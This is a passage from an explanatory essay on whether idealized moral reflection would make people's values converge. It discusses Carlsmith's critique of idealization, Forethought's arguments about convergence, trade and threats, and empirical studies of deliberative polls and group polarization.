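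In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith extended these doubts to the idealizations that people discuss in connection with AI. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate moving mirrors that compute something no human could understand. The ordinary Joe would rather create happy puppies, which galaxy Joe calls a ridiculous mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious, or he may have gone wrong. If things are valuable for Joe because his idealized self would value them, he has no independent fact he can use to check.

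Carlsmith considers several ways to pick out the right procedure, including giving the ideal self all the facts. Facts alone don't determine how much weight to give simple principles against strong intuitions about cases, and the order in which a person learns them may change the result. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who reads it will be glad afterwards, but that doesn't show whether the ideal self should read it.

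Another way to choose a procedure for reflection is to use whichever one the person now prefers. But people are often torn about procedures too, and may be wrong about them. It also isn't obvious why someone's views about procedures should outrank other things they value, such as their love of puppies.

The remaining option is to use the procedure that the ideal self would choose, but this is circular, like asking a group to choose its voting system by using the best voting system. Also requiring that people approve of the procedure after going through it doesn't help much. Someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing, since it led to more paperclips.

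Choosing among procedures therefore requires a further standard, which idealization was supposed to provide. Carlsmith allows that the procedures might converge, or at least agree on some things. For example, hardly any plausible ideal version of him would want to spend his resources on eating bricks or torturing cats. He concludes that ideal selves can be useful advisers, but the person still has to choose which to follow. This is a serious problem for any proposal that treats a procedure's output as correct by definition. It matters less to someone who only wants a better judge than their present self, such as the same person after a week of rest and reading.

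### The case for convergence

None of this shows that people would reach different conclusions after reflection. Some moral disputes rest on factual mistakes, and others rest on errors of reasoning that people would admit once someone pointed them out. Forethought expects advanced AI to remove a great many errors of both kinds. In a discussion under *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, one commenter argues that human values would not all end up in the same place. Another replies that a Catholic and a utilitarian want different futures now, but that Catholicism is false and would not survive reflection, so their extrapolated values might not conflict. Even if that is right about Catholicism, it removes only one source of disagreement and doesn't show what values the former Catholic would adopt instead.

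Humans may also be very bad at moral philosophy. Bostrom compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs that can barely walk on their hind legs. If so, the long disagreements among philosophers may reflect the limits of human brains, and better reasoners might settle them. Those reasoners could also test for path dependence by simulating billions of reflections from different starting points. If the simulations all ended in the same place, people would have a good reason to take the result seriously.

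Experience may also teach people what is good. Forethought discusses a theory that goodness is a property of certain experiences, and that anyone who has such an experience is inclined to believe it is good. Minds with very different starting points would then be inclined toward the same beliefs. Forethought sees some merit in this theory but advises against confidence in it.

How much pull is enough? The opening section described reflection as a random walk, in which people who start together drift apart. A small change to the arithmetic makes a large difference. Let x be the distance of a person's view from some common destination, let e be a random step with a typical size of 1, and let k be the share of the remaining distance that good arguments remove at each step:

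x(next) = (1 − k) × x + e

With no pull (k = 0), the typical distance after 10,000 steps is 100. With a 1% pull (k = 0.01), it levels off at about 7, however long people keep thinking. So weak reasons can keep people's views close together indefinitely, provided they pull everyone towards the same answer on every question that matters.

### What present agreement shows

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. *Convergence and Compromise*, a Forethought paper by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that this is weak evidence that their views would eventually converge. Health is useful whatever a person wants, so someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences will both want to cure diseases. But given the technology to pursue their aims much further, the first might move towards uniform bliss in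 which people have hardly any preferences left, which the second would regard as a disaster.

Pressure to conform also makes people look more alike. In 1890, after years of US government pressure, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that ended plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, so outward conformity eventually became sincere belief. Similar pressure might well produce agreement in the future, but the agreement would depend on who had the power to apply it.

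The remaining reason to discount present agreement is that people have done little moral reflection so far. In the random walk, they are still close to the starting point. Future steps may also be larger, because people could alter their own minds or rely on AI advisers with different training and personalities.

Moral progress is a more hopeful sign, since many societies have abolished slavery and extended rights to women over the last few centuries. Forethought replies that people who grew up with modern values will naturally see history as progress towards them, and that an industrial revolution in a different country might have spread different values. Even if the progress is real, much of it came from people who campaigned on their own behalf. Chickens cannot do this, and future AI systems might not if their makers design them never to complain. These replies weaken the case for expecting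 convergence, but they aren't evidence that careful reflection would make people's views diverge.

### Free parameters

Forethought's main argument is about whether most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. The argument covers two possibilities about the nature of ethics.

According to *moral realism*, moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. Better reasoners might then discover the same facts, but Forethought expects most people to find the truth very strange and doubts that they would follow it. Many people believe they ought to give more to charity but don't. If moral beliefs always motivate people to act, people may avoid learning the truth. Someone might buy their partner a birthday present even though they suspect that, after long reflection, they would give the money to strangers instead.

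According to *moral anti-realism*, no such independent facts exist. A person's values might then be whatever they would endorse after reflecting in the way they prefer. People would find those values easier to follow, but would have less reason to arrive at the same ones. Forethought points to the many "free parameters" of ethics, which are choices that neither logic nor evidence settles. Even two people who want to maximize total happiness must agree on what happiness is, which kinds of mind produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best. People who also value other things would have to agree on what those things are, how to trade one good against another, and whether more of a good thing eventually matters less. People must also choose how to reflect, including how far they should be willing to move from their first intuitions.

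Small chances of disagreement can add up over many choices. If two people faced ten such choices and had a 90% chance of matching on each, independently of the others, they would match on all ten only 35% of the time. Assuming independence may be too pessimistic, because one powerful argument could settle several choices at once.

The argument also relies on a premise from an earlier Forethought essay, that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the value humanity could achieve. If that is true, two people who differ slightly about happiness could each see the other's ideal future as mostly wasted. Otherwise, rough agreement may be enough. Yudkowsky's proposal requires much less agreement than Forethought's standard when it only has to rule out disasters, and about as much when it has to choose the best use of a galaxy.

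Forethought thinks shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to a narrow target. If people do converge on one, something about the world, such as stronger arguments for the correct view, would have to lead them there, and it would probably affect other thinking beings too. This is a problem for anyone who expects humans to converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems.

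### Trade between people who still disagree

Forethought puts more hope in partial convergence, in which only a minority of people, but at least one in a million, would reach the correct view and want to act on it. That minority could bargain with everyone else. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar society, and a small group wants as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the small group every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups could also share resources. If one cares about bliss and another about wisdom, they might create beings with plenty of both.

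Trade works less well between groups that always want more of the same resources for incompatible uses. Two religions that each want the universe to worship their own god have little to offer each other, although either could probably trade with environmentalists. Trade also requires that people with the correct view have some power when bargaining starts, which is less likely if a few people control everything. MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate to 5 to 10%.

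Threats could undo much of this. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her what she wants. Bob loses whether he gives in or refuses. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who do. And if suffering counts for more than happiness, or takes fewer resources to create, carrying out even a few threats could cancel most of the good in the future.

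Yudkowsky added a related warning to his own account in 2023, crediting Thomas Cederborg. Bostrom had proposed a model of moral bargaining in which, if talks fail, a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator. Suppose that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as the others' preferred future is good. Count that good future as 1 and an empty universe as 0. For the other 99%, the expected value of failed talks is:

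(0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × −100) = −0.01

Everyone else would do better to let the 1% have all the resources in exchange for not creating the hell. The 1% need not be bluffing, because they actually want the hell. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use a random dictator as the fallback. But bargainers need some rule for what happens when talks fail, and people with different values have reason to want different rules. A legal system that reliably prevented destructive threats would help, though Forethought is not sure that all sides would accept one or that it would last.

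## Deliberative polls: representative groups with balanced information

Proposals that define good values by long reflection rely on a kind of thinking that nobody has ever observed. Political scientists have come closest to observing it in deliberative polls. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, ran the first one, and he and his colleagues have run them since the 1990s.

### How a deliberative poll works

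Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the steps for a poll of American voters held in Dallas in September 2019:

1. A survey company recruits a random sample of the public and asks for their opinions. In Dallas, people rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor).
2. Participants receive a briefing that sets out the arguments for and against each proposal. A committee of people with opposing views has checked it for balance and accuracy.
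3. The participants gather, usually for a long weekend, and the organizers assign them at random to small groups. The Dallas groups averaged 13 people.
4. A moderator takes each group through the arguments on both sides without revealing a view.
5. Each group agrees on questions and puts them to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
6. Participants answer the original survey again, in private.
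7. Where the budget allows, a control group answers both surveys.

Groups in a deliberative poll do not have to reach a joint decision, unlike citizens' juries, which try to agree on a recommendation. Moderators discourage people from announcing which policy they prefer and ask them to talk about what each policy would do. The discussion seems to matter, since Fishkin and his co-authors report that in earlier polls people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

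### Full-consideration attitudes

The purpose of all this is to bring people nearer to their full-consideration attitudes, the fully informed and fully reflective views introduced in the opening section. Luskin and colleagues take this, by definition, to be the attitude that best fits a person's own values and interests. If A is someone's present attitude and A\* their full-consideration attitude, both on a scale from 0 to 1, then

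appropriateness = 1 − |A − A\*|

Someone whose position on one policy is 0.5 now and would be 0.8 after idealized reflection scores 0.7. If a weekend of discussion moves them to 0.6, their score rises to 0.8.

Deliberative polls cannot directly test whether people move toward A\*, because no survey records A\*. A move from 0.5 to 0.6 is toward A\* if A\* is 0.8 but away from it if A\* is 0.2, and the data look the same either way. Luskin and colleagues therefore look for indirect evidence by working out what changes to expect if people mostly respond to arguments and what changes to expect if they mostly respond to one another.

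### Twenty-one polls

Luskin and colleagues looked for three expected effects of group discussion in 21 deliberative polls held from 1994 to 2009, mostly in the United States and Britain. The first is that members' views converge, because people want approval and dislike conflict. The second is that the group moves further in the direction it already leaned, as like-minded groups often do. The third is that poorer, less educated and female members give way to the others. The polls contained 372 small groups, which gives 2,601 cases when each group is counted once for every issue it discussed.

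The spread of opinion fell in 59.5% of cases, but the average fall across all cases was a tiny 0.013. If twenty people held views between 0.2 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.245, and one moved from 0.2 to 0.3, another moved from 1 to 0.9, and nobody else moved, the standard deviation would fall by 0.015, more than the average in the polls. Groups moved towards the nearer extreme in only 45.4% of cases. They moved towards the starting views of their men, or of their richer or better educated members, in slightly under half of cases.

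Participants' answers moved by an average of 0.203, about a fifth of the scale, but so many of these moves offset one another that the spread of answers hardly changed.

Discussion may explain little of even this small fall in spread. The main analysis compares opinions before and after deliberation without subtracting the change in a control group. If re-asking alone lowered the variance as much as it did for the controls that Goyal and colleagues studied, a standard deviation of 0.245 would fall by 0.007 or 0.008, more than half of the observed 0.013. This comparison is rough because the polls covered different topics, and Luskin and colleagues often averaged several questions into one attitude, which should make answers fluctuate less. Still, the effect of deliberation on spread in those 21 polls could be close to zero.

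### Why good reasons can push people apart

Luskin and colleagues argue that everyday life distorts opinions in two opposite ways. People who hear only their own side end up further apart than they would after full consideration, while people who have paid no attention tend to sit near the middle, closer together than they would be if they had thought about the issue. Luskin and colleagues argue that weighing reasons honestly should partly undo both distortions.

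Suppose a town is considering whether to add fluoride to its water, and after full consideration four residents would rate the idea 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. If they have never thought about it, they might start at 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. A good discussion that moves each of them halfway to their considered view leaves them at 0.25, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.75, and the standard deviation rises from 0.07 to 0.19. If partisan news had instead driven them to 0, 0, 1 and 1, the same discussion would lower the standard deviation from 0.50 to 0.40. Everyone gets closer to their considered view in both cases. If people start too close together about as often as they start too far apart, disagreement should narrow about half the time.

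The reasoning is sound, but the 21 polls support it only weakly. Random fluctuation would also produce a near-even split between narrowing and widening, so the split is evidence against strong pressure to conform but doesn't show that people weighed what they heard. The reasoning can also be made to fit any result afterwards, because one can say that the outside world had driven people apart if their opinions converge, or had kept them ignorant if they diverge. It can be tested only if it predicts in advance which disputes will narrow.

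Fishkin and his co-authors predicted that Democrats and Republicans in the Dallas poll would move closer together on the issues that divided them most sharply, because supporters of each party had probably heard little from the other side.

### America in One Room

523 participants completed America in One Room, a deliberative poll with a control group of 844. Its 47 proposals covered immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. On 26 of them, at least 15% of one party started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of the other party started at the opposite end, and most members of each party who had an opinion leaned toward their own party's end.

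Fishkin and colleagues report that the two parties' average ratings moved closer on 22 of these 26 proposals. They count the change as significant on 19, including one where the gap did not shrink significantly but both parties ended up in favor. On the other 21 proposals, the parties moved significantly closer only five times. The control group barely changed. The difference between the two sets of proposals fits the prediction, though the gap also had less room to narrow where the parties started closer together.

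| Proposal | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protecting immigrants brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
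| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

Some of these changes are very large for one weekend. Support among Democrats for the savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to return fell from 79% to 40%. But across all 26 proposals, the average gap between the parties fell only from 3.9 points to 3.0, so about three-quarters of the disagreement remained.

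The parties seldom converged on a position between their starting views. Both became more welcoming to refugees, with Republicans moving further. Both also became more doubtful about the minimum wage, but there Democrats moved further, partly because they worried about imposing one wage on places with very different costs. Both parties might move in the same direction because they found the same arguments convincing. A slanted event could also produce this pattern, but a simple political slant would not easily explain why participants moved left on immigration and right on the economy.

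People who started at 0 or 10 also moved towards the other side on all 26 proposals. Some of that was inevitable, since a person at 10 can only stay or go down. But the effect was still significant on every proposal when Fishkin and his co-authors compared these people with controls who began at the same extremes.

Better information probably helps less where the parties want different things. Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues* is an interview with the organizers of a later poll in the series, on reforms to American democracy. After 12 hours of deliberation, Democrats and Republicans were still far apart on the Electoral College, which formally elects the president. Larry Diamond, an organizer, was not surprised, because he saw an obvious conflict of partisan interest.

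### Ten months later

The Dallas participants returned home during a bitter presidential campaign. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues asked them the same policy questions again in July 2020 and reported the results in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024). They combined each person's answers to the 26 partisan proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue area | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
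|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

After ten months, most of the change in participants' policy views had disappeared, except on health care. Once the researchers adjusted for changes in the control group over the same period, there appeared to be no lasting effect on policy views. Participants' warmer feelings towards the other party had also faded.

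The survey a year after the event asked about voting but did not repeat the policy questions. Among participants, 59.5% intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% of controls. The authors attribute the difference to a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely, learned more about politics and felt more confident that their opinions were worth hearing.

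Much of that gap may have existed from the start. Before the weekend, participants were 0.33 points more liberal than controls on the policy score, and the controls included more Republicans and more people with no education beyond high school. Fishkin and colleagues show that these differences stayed about the same from one survey to the next, which rules out uneven dropout as the cause of the voting gap, but the groups still differed. They also adjusted for these differences statistically. The gap between the candidates was 24 points wider among participants than among controls. The researchers could trace about two percentage points of extra support for Biden to changes of opinion over the weekend, and about six among people with policy scores near the middle.

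The authors argue that reversion does not make a deliberative poll less useful as public consultation, since a government wants to know what people think while the arguments are fresh. Reversion matters more for idealized reflection, because a considered view that lasts less than ten months is a poor candidate for the end point of someone's thinking. However, the participants did not deliberate during those months. They forgot things, saw their usual friends and watched campaign advertisements. The follow-up shows that the new opinions did not last in ordinary life, but not whether they would have lasted if people had kept deliberating. The organizers could have examined this by bringing the same people back for a second weekend.

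### Reshuffled opinions

The two online polls that Goyal and colleagues analyzed were much larger. The 2022 poll had 6,342 participants in 32 countries, who discussed bullying and harassment in virtual worlds. The 2023 poll had 1,529 participants in four countries, who discussed generative AI. Stanford ran both polls with Meta. Software moderated the discussions instead of a person, and gave each speaker up to 45 seconds.

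Deliberation changed how people ranked relative to one another, from most opposed to most in favor, more than simply answering twice did. This was true on 69 of 71 questions (97%) in 2022 and 41 of 44 (93%) in 2023. Its effect on disagreement was much less consistent. Among those who deliberated, the variance of opinion fell on 43 questions and rose on 28 in 2022, and fell on 40 and rose on 4 in 2023.

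The 2022 results are the best evidence that deliberation can widen disagreement. The controls' answers converged on nearly every question, so the increase in disagreement among deliberators on 39% of questions is hard to attribute to the survey itself. Disagreement may have increased because people who had been guessing near the middle found out what they thought. Goyal and colleagues suggest that whether disagreement grows or shrinks depends on the issue, the arguments raised and people's initial views, but they did not predict the direction for each question.

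Transcripts from a third poll provide some evidence of what moved people. In 2021, 617 participants from American colleges and universities discussed eight proposals, such as a wealth tax and a national popular vote for president, in 116 small groups. Goyal and colleagues used a language model to rate each statement as opposed (0), neutral (1) or supportive (2). In a group whose statements averaged 1.5, opinion typically ended 0.8 points higher on the ten-point scale than in a group that averaged 1, after adjusting for where the groups had started. The link was stronger when speakers backed their views with examples or anecdotes, while new ideas made no detectable difference. The pattern also held, a little more weakly, for people who said nothing about the proposal, so speakers announcing changes of mind they had already made cannot fully explain it.

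This poll had no control group, and something else about a group could have affected both its discussion and its members' opinions. But participants were assigned to groups at random. If what they heard did change their views, some of them would have left with different opinions had they been placed in another group, which is path dependence on a small scale.

A poll with many groups can still give a repeatable overall result. If chance made the average rating vary by one point from group to group, the average over the roughly forty groups at the Dallas event would vary by only about 0.16 points (1 ÷ √40) from one run of the poll to the next. Averaging does not remove influences that every group shares, such as the briefing and the experts. Luskin and colleagues measured changes within groups in the 21 polls but did not compare the final results of different events, so their work does not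 show whether separate events reach the same result. Three of those polls were held in 1996 with customers of three different utilities, all on future electricity supply, so such a comparison may be possible.

### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

People may come to see a dispute in the same way even if they still want different things. List, Luskin and colleagues (2012) tested for this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, using data from deliberative polls on how people rank a set of options.

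Suppose three residents rank three plans for a rough road through a rainforest:

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Close it | Leave it | Pave it |
| Ben | Leave it | Pave it | Close it |
| Cal | Pave it | Close it | Leave it |

Two of the three residents prefer closing the road to leaving it as it is, two prefer leaving it to paving it, and two prefer paving it to closing it. Each option loses a majority vote to one of the others, so the result depends on the order of the votes. If the residents first choose between closing and leaving, and then put the winner against paving, they pave the road. If they first choose between leaving and paving, and then put the winner against closing, they close it.

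Ana and Ben both see the plans as running from least road to most, and like a plan less the further it is from their favorite. Cal doesn't, but suppose Cal starts to do the same and now prefers leaving the road to closing it. Everyone's first choice stays the same, but leaving the road now beats both alternatives, whatever the order of the votes. Rankings that all fit one line in this way are called *single-peaked*, and they rule out such circles.

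List and colleagues found that rankings came closer to this pattern after deliberation, especially on low-profile issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. People coming to favor the same option did not fully explain the change. Deliberation can therefore make a group's decision more repeatable without bringing its members' favorite options any closer together.

Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, approached the same idea by a different route. They studied 19 forums, mostly small panels of citizens who met for one to four days. Before and after, each participant sorted a few dozen statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree", then ranked the policy options. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculated how closely the two agreed about the statements, r(statements), and about the options, r(options).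 Both are correlations, from −1 to 1. The inconsistency of a pair is

d = |r(statements) − r(options)| ÷ √2

A pair who agree strongly about the issue (0.8) but slightly oppose each other on what to do (−0.2) have a distance, d, of 0.71. A pair with 0.1 on both have a d of zero, because they agree equally weakly about the issue and about what to do. The group's score, the Deliberative Reason Index, rises as these distances shrink, so a group can score high without reaching consensus.

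The most dramatic case concerned the Bloomfield Track, a road in the Daintree rainforest in Australia. At first the 12 panel members agreed fairly well about the statements but not about the options. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this mismatch on misleading claims by both environmental and development campaigns. After four days the index had risen from −0.07 to 0.49, and the members had also moved towards agreement on what to do. The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums, but only two studies had control groups. In one, the index fell from 0.40 to 0.28 among controls and rose in both deliberating groups. In the other, it rose by 0.02 among controls and 0.13 among those who deliberated.

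If people conformed only on the options, their positions on the statements would no longer match, so this kind of conformity would not easily produce the result. Conformity could produce it if people adopted a whole account of the issue together, and a group that shared one mistaken account would score well. The researchers reply that some pairs became more consistent while still disagreeing about both the statements and the options, and that everyone answered in private.

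### Who takes part, who writes the briefing and who runs the study

A random invitation doesn't produce a random sample, because people can decline. Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that men, young people, the less educated and people with little interest in the topic are under-represented. People willing to spend a weekend discussing politics may also be easier to persuade than those who stay at home, so the polls could overstate how far the public would move. The Dallas organizers partly answer this concern by reporting that, before the event, participants and controls were almost equally likely to think that people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons. But everyone in both groups had already agreed to join a survey panel, so both may differ from the wider public.

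The briefing is harder to deal with. If it leaves out an important consideration, every group starts without it, and the groups may reach the same conclusions for that reason. A committee drawn from both parties should catch partisan slant but is less likely to notice an assumption that both parties share. The choice of proposals also matters. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* reports that Fishkin and his colleagues had a panel of liberal and conservative political scientists choose the proposals for the poll on democratic reform. Comparison with the control group measures the effect of the whole event, so it can't show what a different briefing would have done. Organizers could find out by having two committees write separate briefings and giving each to half the groups at random.

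Most of this research also comes from people with a stake in the method. Fishkin co-wrote the 21-poll analysis, both papers on the Dallas poll and the study of single-peaked rankings. The foundation that helped to convene the Dallas event paid for the follow-up. Niemeyer and colleagues set out to answer sceptics of deliberative democracy, using an index they had designed. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, and the Dallas team reported that its own results faded and made the data public. But they are a reason to rely more on the researchers' measurements than on their interpretations, particularly where researchers treat a near-zero average as evidence of high-quality deliberation.

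Finally, all of these events were short. Twelve hours is well under 1% of a working year. A person's opinions might move towards their full-consideration attitude in the first twelve hours, as they learn the standard arguments, and then move back as they find the replies. Niemeyer and colleagues expected longer forums to do better and found no sign that they did, but most of their forums lasted three or four days, which is too narrow a range to show what a month would do.

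## Discussion among like-minded people

Deliberative polls bring together people who disagree and give them a briefing that covers both sides. Most political talk is instead among friends, colleagues and fellow party members, who tend to share the same views and know the same arguments. Since the 1960s, psychologists have found that such groups often become more extreme as they talk, an effect they call *group polarization*.

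### Boulder and Colorado Springs

Two of the researchers behind the Phoenix juries studied this effect on political questions in 2005. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment with 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. They met in ten small groups, each from a single city, to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Members wrote down their views privately, tried to agree on a group position, and then privately wrote down their views again.

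The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. People in Colorado Springs who had been roughly neutral about a climate treaty ended up firmly against it. Members of each group came to agree more with one another, but the two cities' views moved further apart.

Both things can happen at once because, for groups of equal size,

total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the groups' means

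Suppose one group of three from each city rates a policy from 0 to 1. (The figures are invented.)

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Boulder group | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 |
| Colorado Springs group | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 |
| Variance within groups | 0.027 | 0.002 |
| Variance of the groups' means | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Total variance | 0.067 | 0.092 |
| Share due to which group a person is in | 60% | 98% |

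Discussion produced strong convergence within each of these Colorado groups but moved the two sides further apart, which someone who watched only one group would miss.

Simply asking people twice tends to narrow the spread of answers, which might account for some of the agreement inside the Colorado groups. It would not easily explain why the cities' views moved apart. But there were only ten groups, and the researchers chose the cities for their contrast. The wider gap also doesn't prove that discussion misled anyone, since the groups may have moved apart for good reasons.

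### Why like-minded groups move further out

In 1961 James Stoner asked people to advise an imaginary person choosing between a safe option and a risky one with a better payoff. They gave riskier advice after a group discussion. Early experimenters thought this meant that groups liked risk, but later work showed that groups which started out cautious became more cautious. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni extended the finding to political attitudes in 1969. French students who liked de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him, and their dislike of Americans also grew. By 1995, more than 200 studies had found that groups polarize when all their members lean the same way, according to Brauer, Judd and Gliner's *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*. Researchers have since tried to reproduce the effect with AI agents.

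One explanation is that most of the arguments like-minded people know favor the same side. Suppose each of four people knows two arguments for a policy and one against, and each person's support for the policy equals the share of arguments they know that favor it. Everyone starts at 2/3 (0.67). If they all know the same argument against, but no two of them know the same argument for, together they know eight for and one against. After they share these arguments, everyone is at 8/9 (0.89). The group has polarized and ends in complete agreement, though nobody gave in to pressure or weighed the arguments incorrectly.

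The same arithmetic predicts that an evenly divided group will move towards the middle. If two members instead each know two arguments against the policy and share a single argument for it, the four people together know five on each side, and everyone ends at 0.5. Vinokur and Burnstein tested a prediction of this kind in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, with 455 undergraduates in groups split into two opposed camps. The camps moved strongly towards each other. They moved less on popular topics, which fits the theory, because people have already heard most of the arguments about them.

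The other main explanation is social comparison. Many people like to see themselves as somewhat better than average in whatever direction their group admires. A person who considers themselves generous towards refugees may discover that everyone else in the room is just as generous, and take a more extreme position to stay above average. If several people do this, the group's average shifts too. Some experimenters found support for this explanation when people polarized after merely seeing how others had answered, without any discussion. Other experiments support the first explanation, because people also polarized after reading new arguments without learning what anyone else thought.

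In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, Burnstein and Vinokur maintained that arguments alone adequately explained polarization. Their critics, Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron, thought that social comparison made people want to move and arguments made it easier. In a 1986 meta-analysis of the published experiments, Daniel Isenberg concluded that both processes contribute and that arguments tend to have the larger effect. But an experimenter can make either effect larger by supplying better arguments or more striking figures about what others think, so this ranking does not show how much each contributes in an ordinary conversation.

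Brauer and colleagues add that repeatedly stating a view can make a person more extreme, even without influence from others. They formed 35 groups of four students who agreed on five political issues, and had them meet in pairs for a minute at a time. A fixed schedule determined how often each student stated a view on an issue and, separately, how often they heard someone else's. Students became more extreme on the issues they had spoken about more often. In a second experiment, the effect was stronger in groups told to reuse one another's arguments than in groups told to avoid them.

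This fits a finding from the previous section. If people change their views because they learn new arguments, discussions with more novelty should change their views more, but Goyal and colleagues detected no such effect in their American student groups. This is only weak evidence against the argument theory, because those groups were not like-minded and the measure of novelty came from a language model.

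The difference between these causes matters for idealized reflection. A lopsided stock of arguments can in principle be corrected by adding the missing ones, which people with unlimited time might find. It is less clear that more time would reduce social comparison, and it could worsen the effect of repetition. Brauer and colleagues cite work by Abraham Tesser and others in which people came to judge something more extremely just by thinking about it for longer. The proposed reason is that they gradually stop attending to whatever doesn't fit their overall view. Someone who reflects alone for a year could therefore become more certain without learning anything.

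### Like-minded groups with a moderator

Sunstein (2009) describes groups of like-minded people as a breeding ground for extreme movements, including terrorist networks, particularly when members can dismiss whatever outsiders say. This claim goes far beyond short experiments with students. Advocates of deliberative democracy object that the experimenters let people chat without the briefings, rules and moderators that a deliberative poll provides.

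In *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013) kept those features and varied only who was in each group. They surveyed adults around Turku in Finland about immigration, scored each from 0 (against) to 14 (in favor), and left out people near the middle. The 207 who took part heard a factual briefing and then spent about four hours, including lunch, in groups of about eight. Some groups contained only opponents of immigration, some only supporters, and some four of each. A moderator read out rules about respecting others, giving reasons and staying open to other views. Another 369 people only filled in the surveys.

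| Starting view and setting | Before | After | Change | Change minus that of controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against, like-minded group | 5.05 | 5.73 | +0.67 | +0.17 |
| Against, mixed group | 4.33 | 6.12 | +1.80 | +1.30 |
| Against, survey only | 4.21 | 4.70 | +0.50 | |
| In favor, like-minded group | 10.44 | 10.73 | +0.29 | +0.80 |
| In favor, mixed group | 9.95 | 9.90 | −0.06 | +0.45 |
| In favor, survey only | 10.06 | 9.55 | −0.51 | |

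Opponents of immigration became more tolerant even when they talked only to other opponents, and after three weeks their average tolerance score had risen further, to 6.15. Grönlund and colleagues conclude that the norms of deliberation curb polarization.

The last column makes that conclusion less secure. Both sides of the control group moved about half a point towards the middle without discussing anything. The researchers suggest that the surveys made these people think about immigration. Chance would also produce this shift, because the study selected people with scores far from the middle, and such scores tend to be closer to the middle when measured again. Compared with controls, opponents in like-minded groups hardly moved, while supporters moved 0.8 points away from the middle.

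The gap between the two sides followed a similar pattern, shrinking by 1.8 points in mixed groups, 1.0 among people who only answered the surveys, and 0.4 in like-minded groups. Unlike Boulder and Colorado Springs, the two sides did not move apart, but talking only among themselves may have kept them further apart than having no group discussion would have. The comparison is rough because there were only five groups of opponents, and the most committed opponents were the most likely to stay away on the day.

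All four kinds of discussion group moved in favor of immigration relative to controls. Perhaps the arguments on that side were better, or people were reluctant to sound hostile in front of a moderator. Facts seem to have played a small part. Correct answers to questions about immigration rose from 43% to 63%, by similar amounts in every kind of group, but people who learned more did not change their opinions more. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) found that the participants who became more extreme in a Finnish experiment on immigration did not differ in social background, thinking or emotional profile from those who became more moderate.

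A later Finnish experiment tested the rules more directly. In *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019), Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund divided people by their attitude to a linguistic minority and randomly assigned them to like-minded discussions with or without deliberative norms. The groups without the norms polarized, and the groups with them did not. All the groups were like-minded, so their composition cannot explain the difference. The result supports the norms taken together, but it comes from one topic in one country.

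### Three people and two minutes

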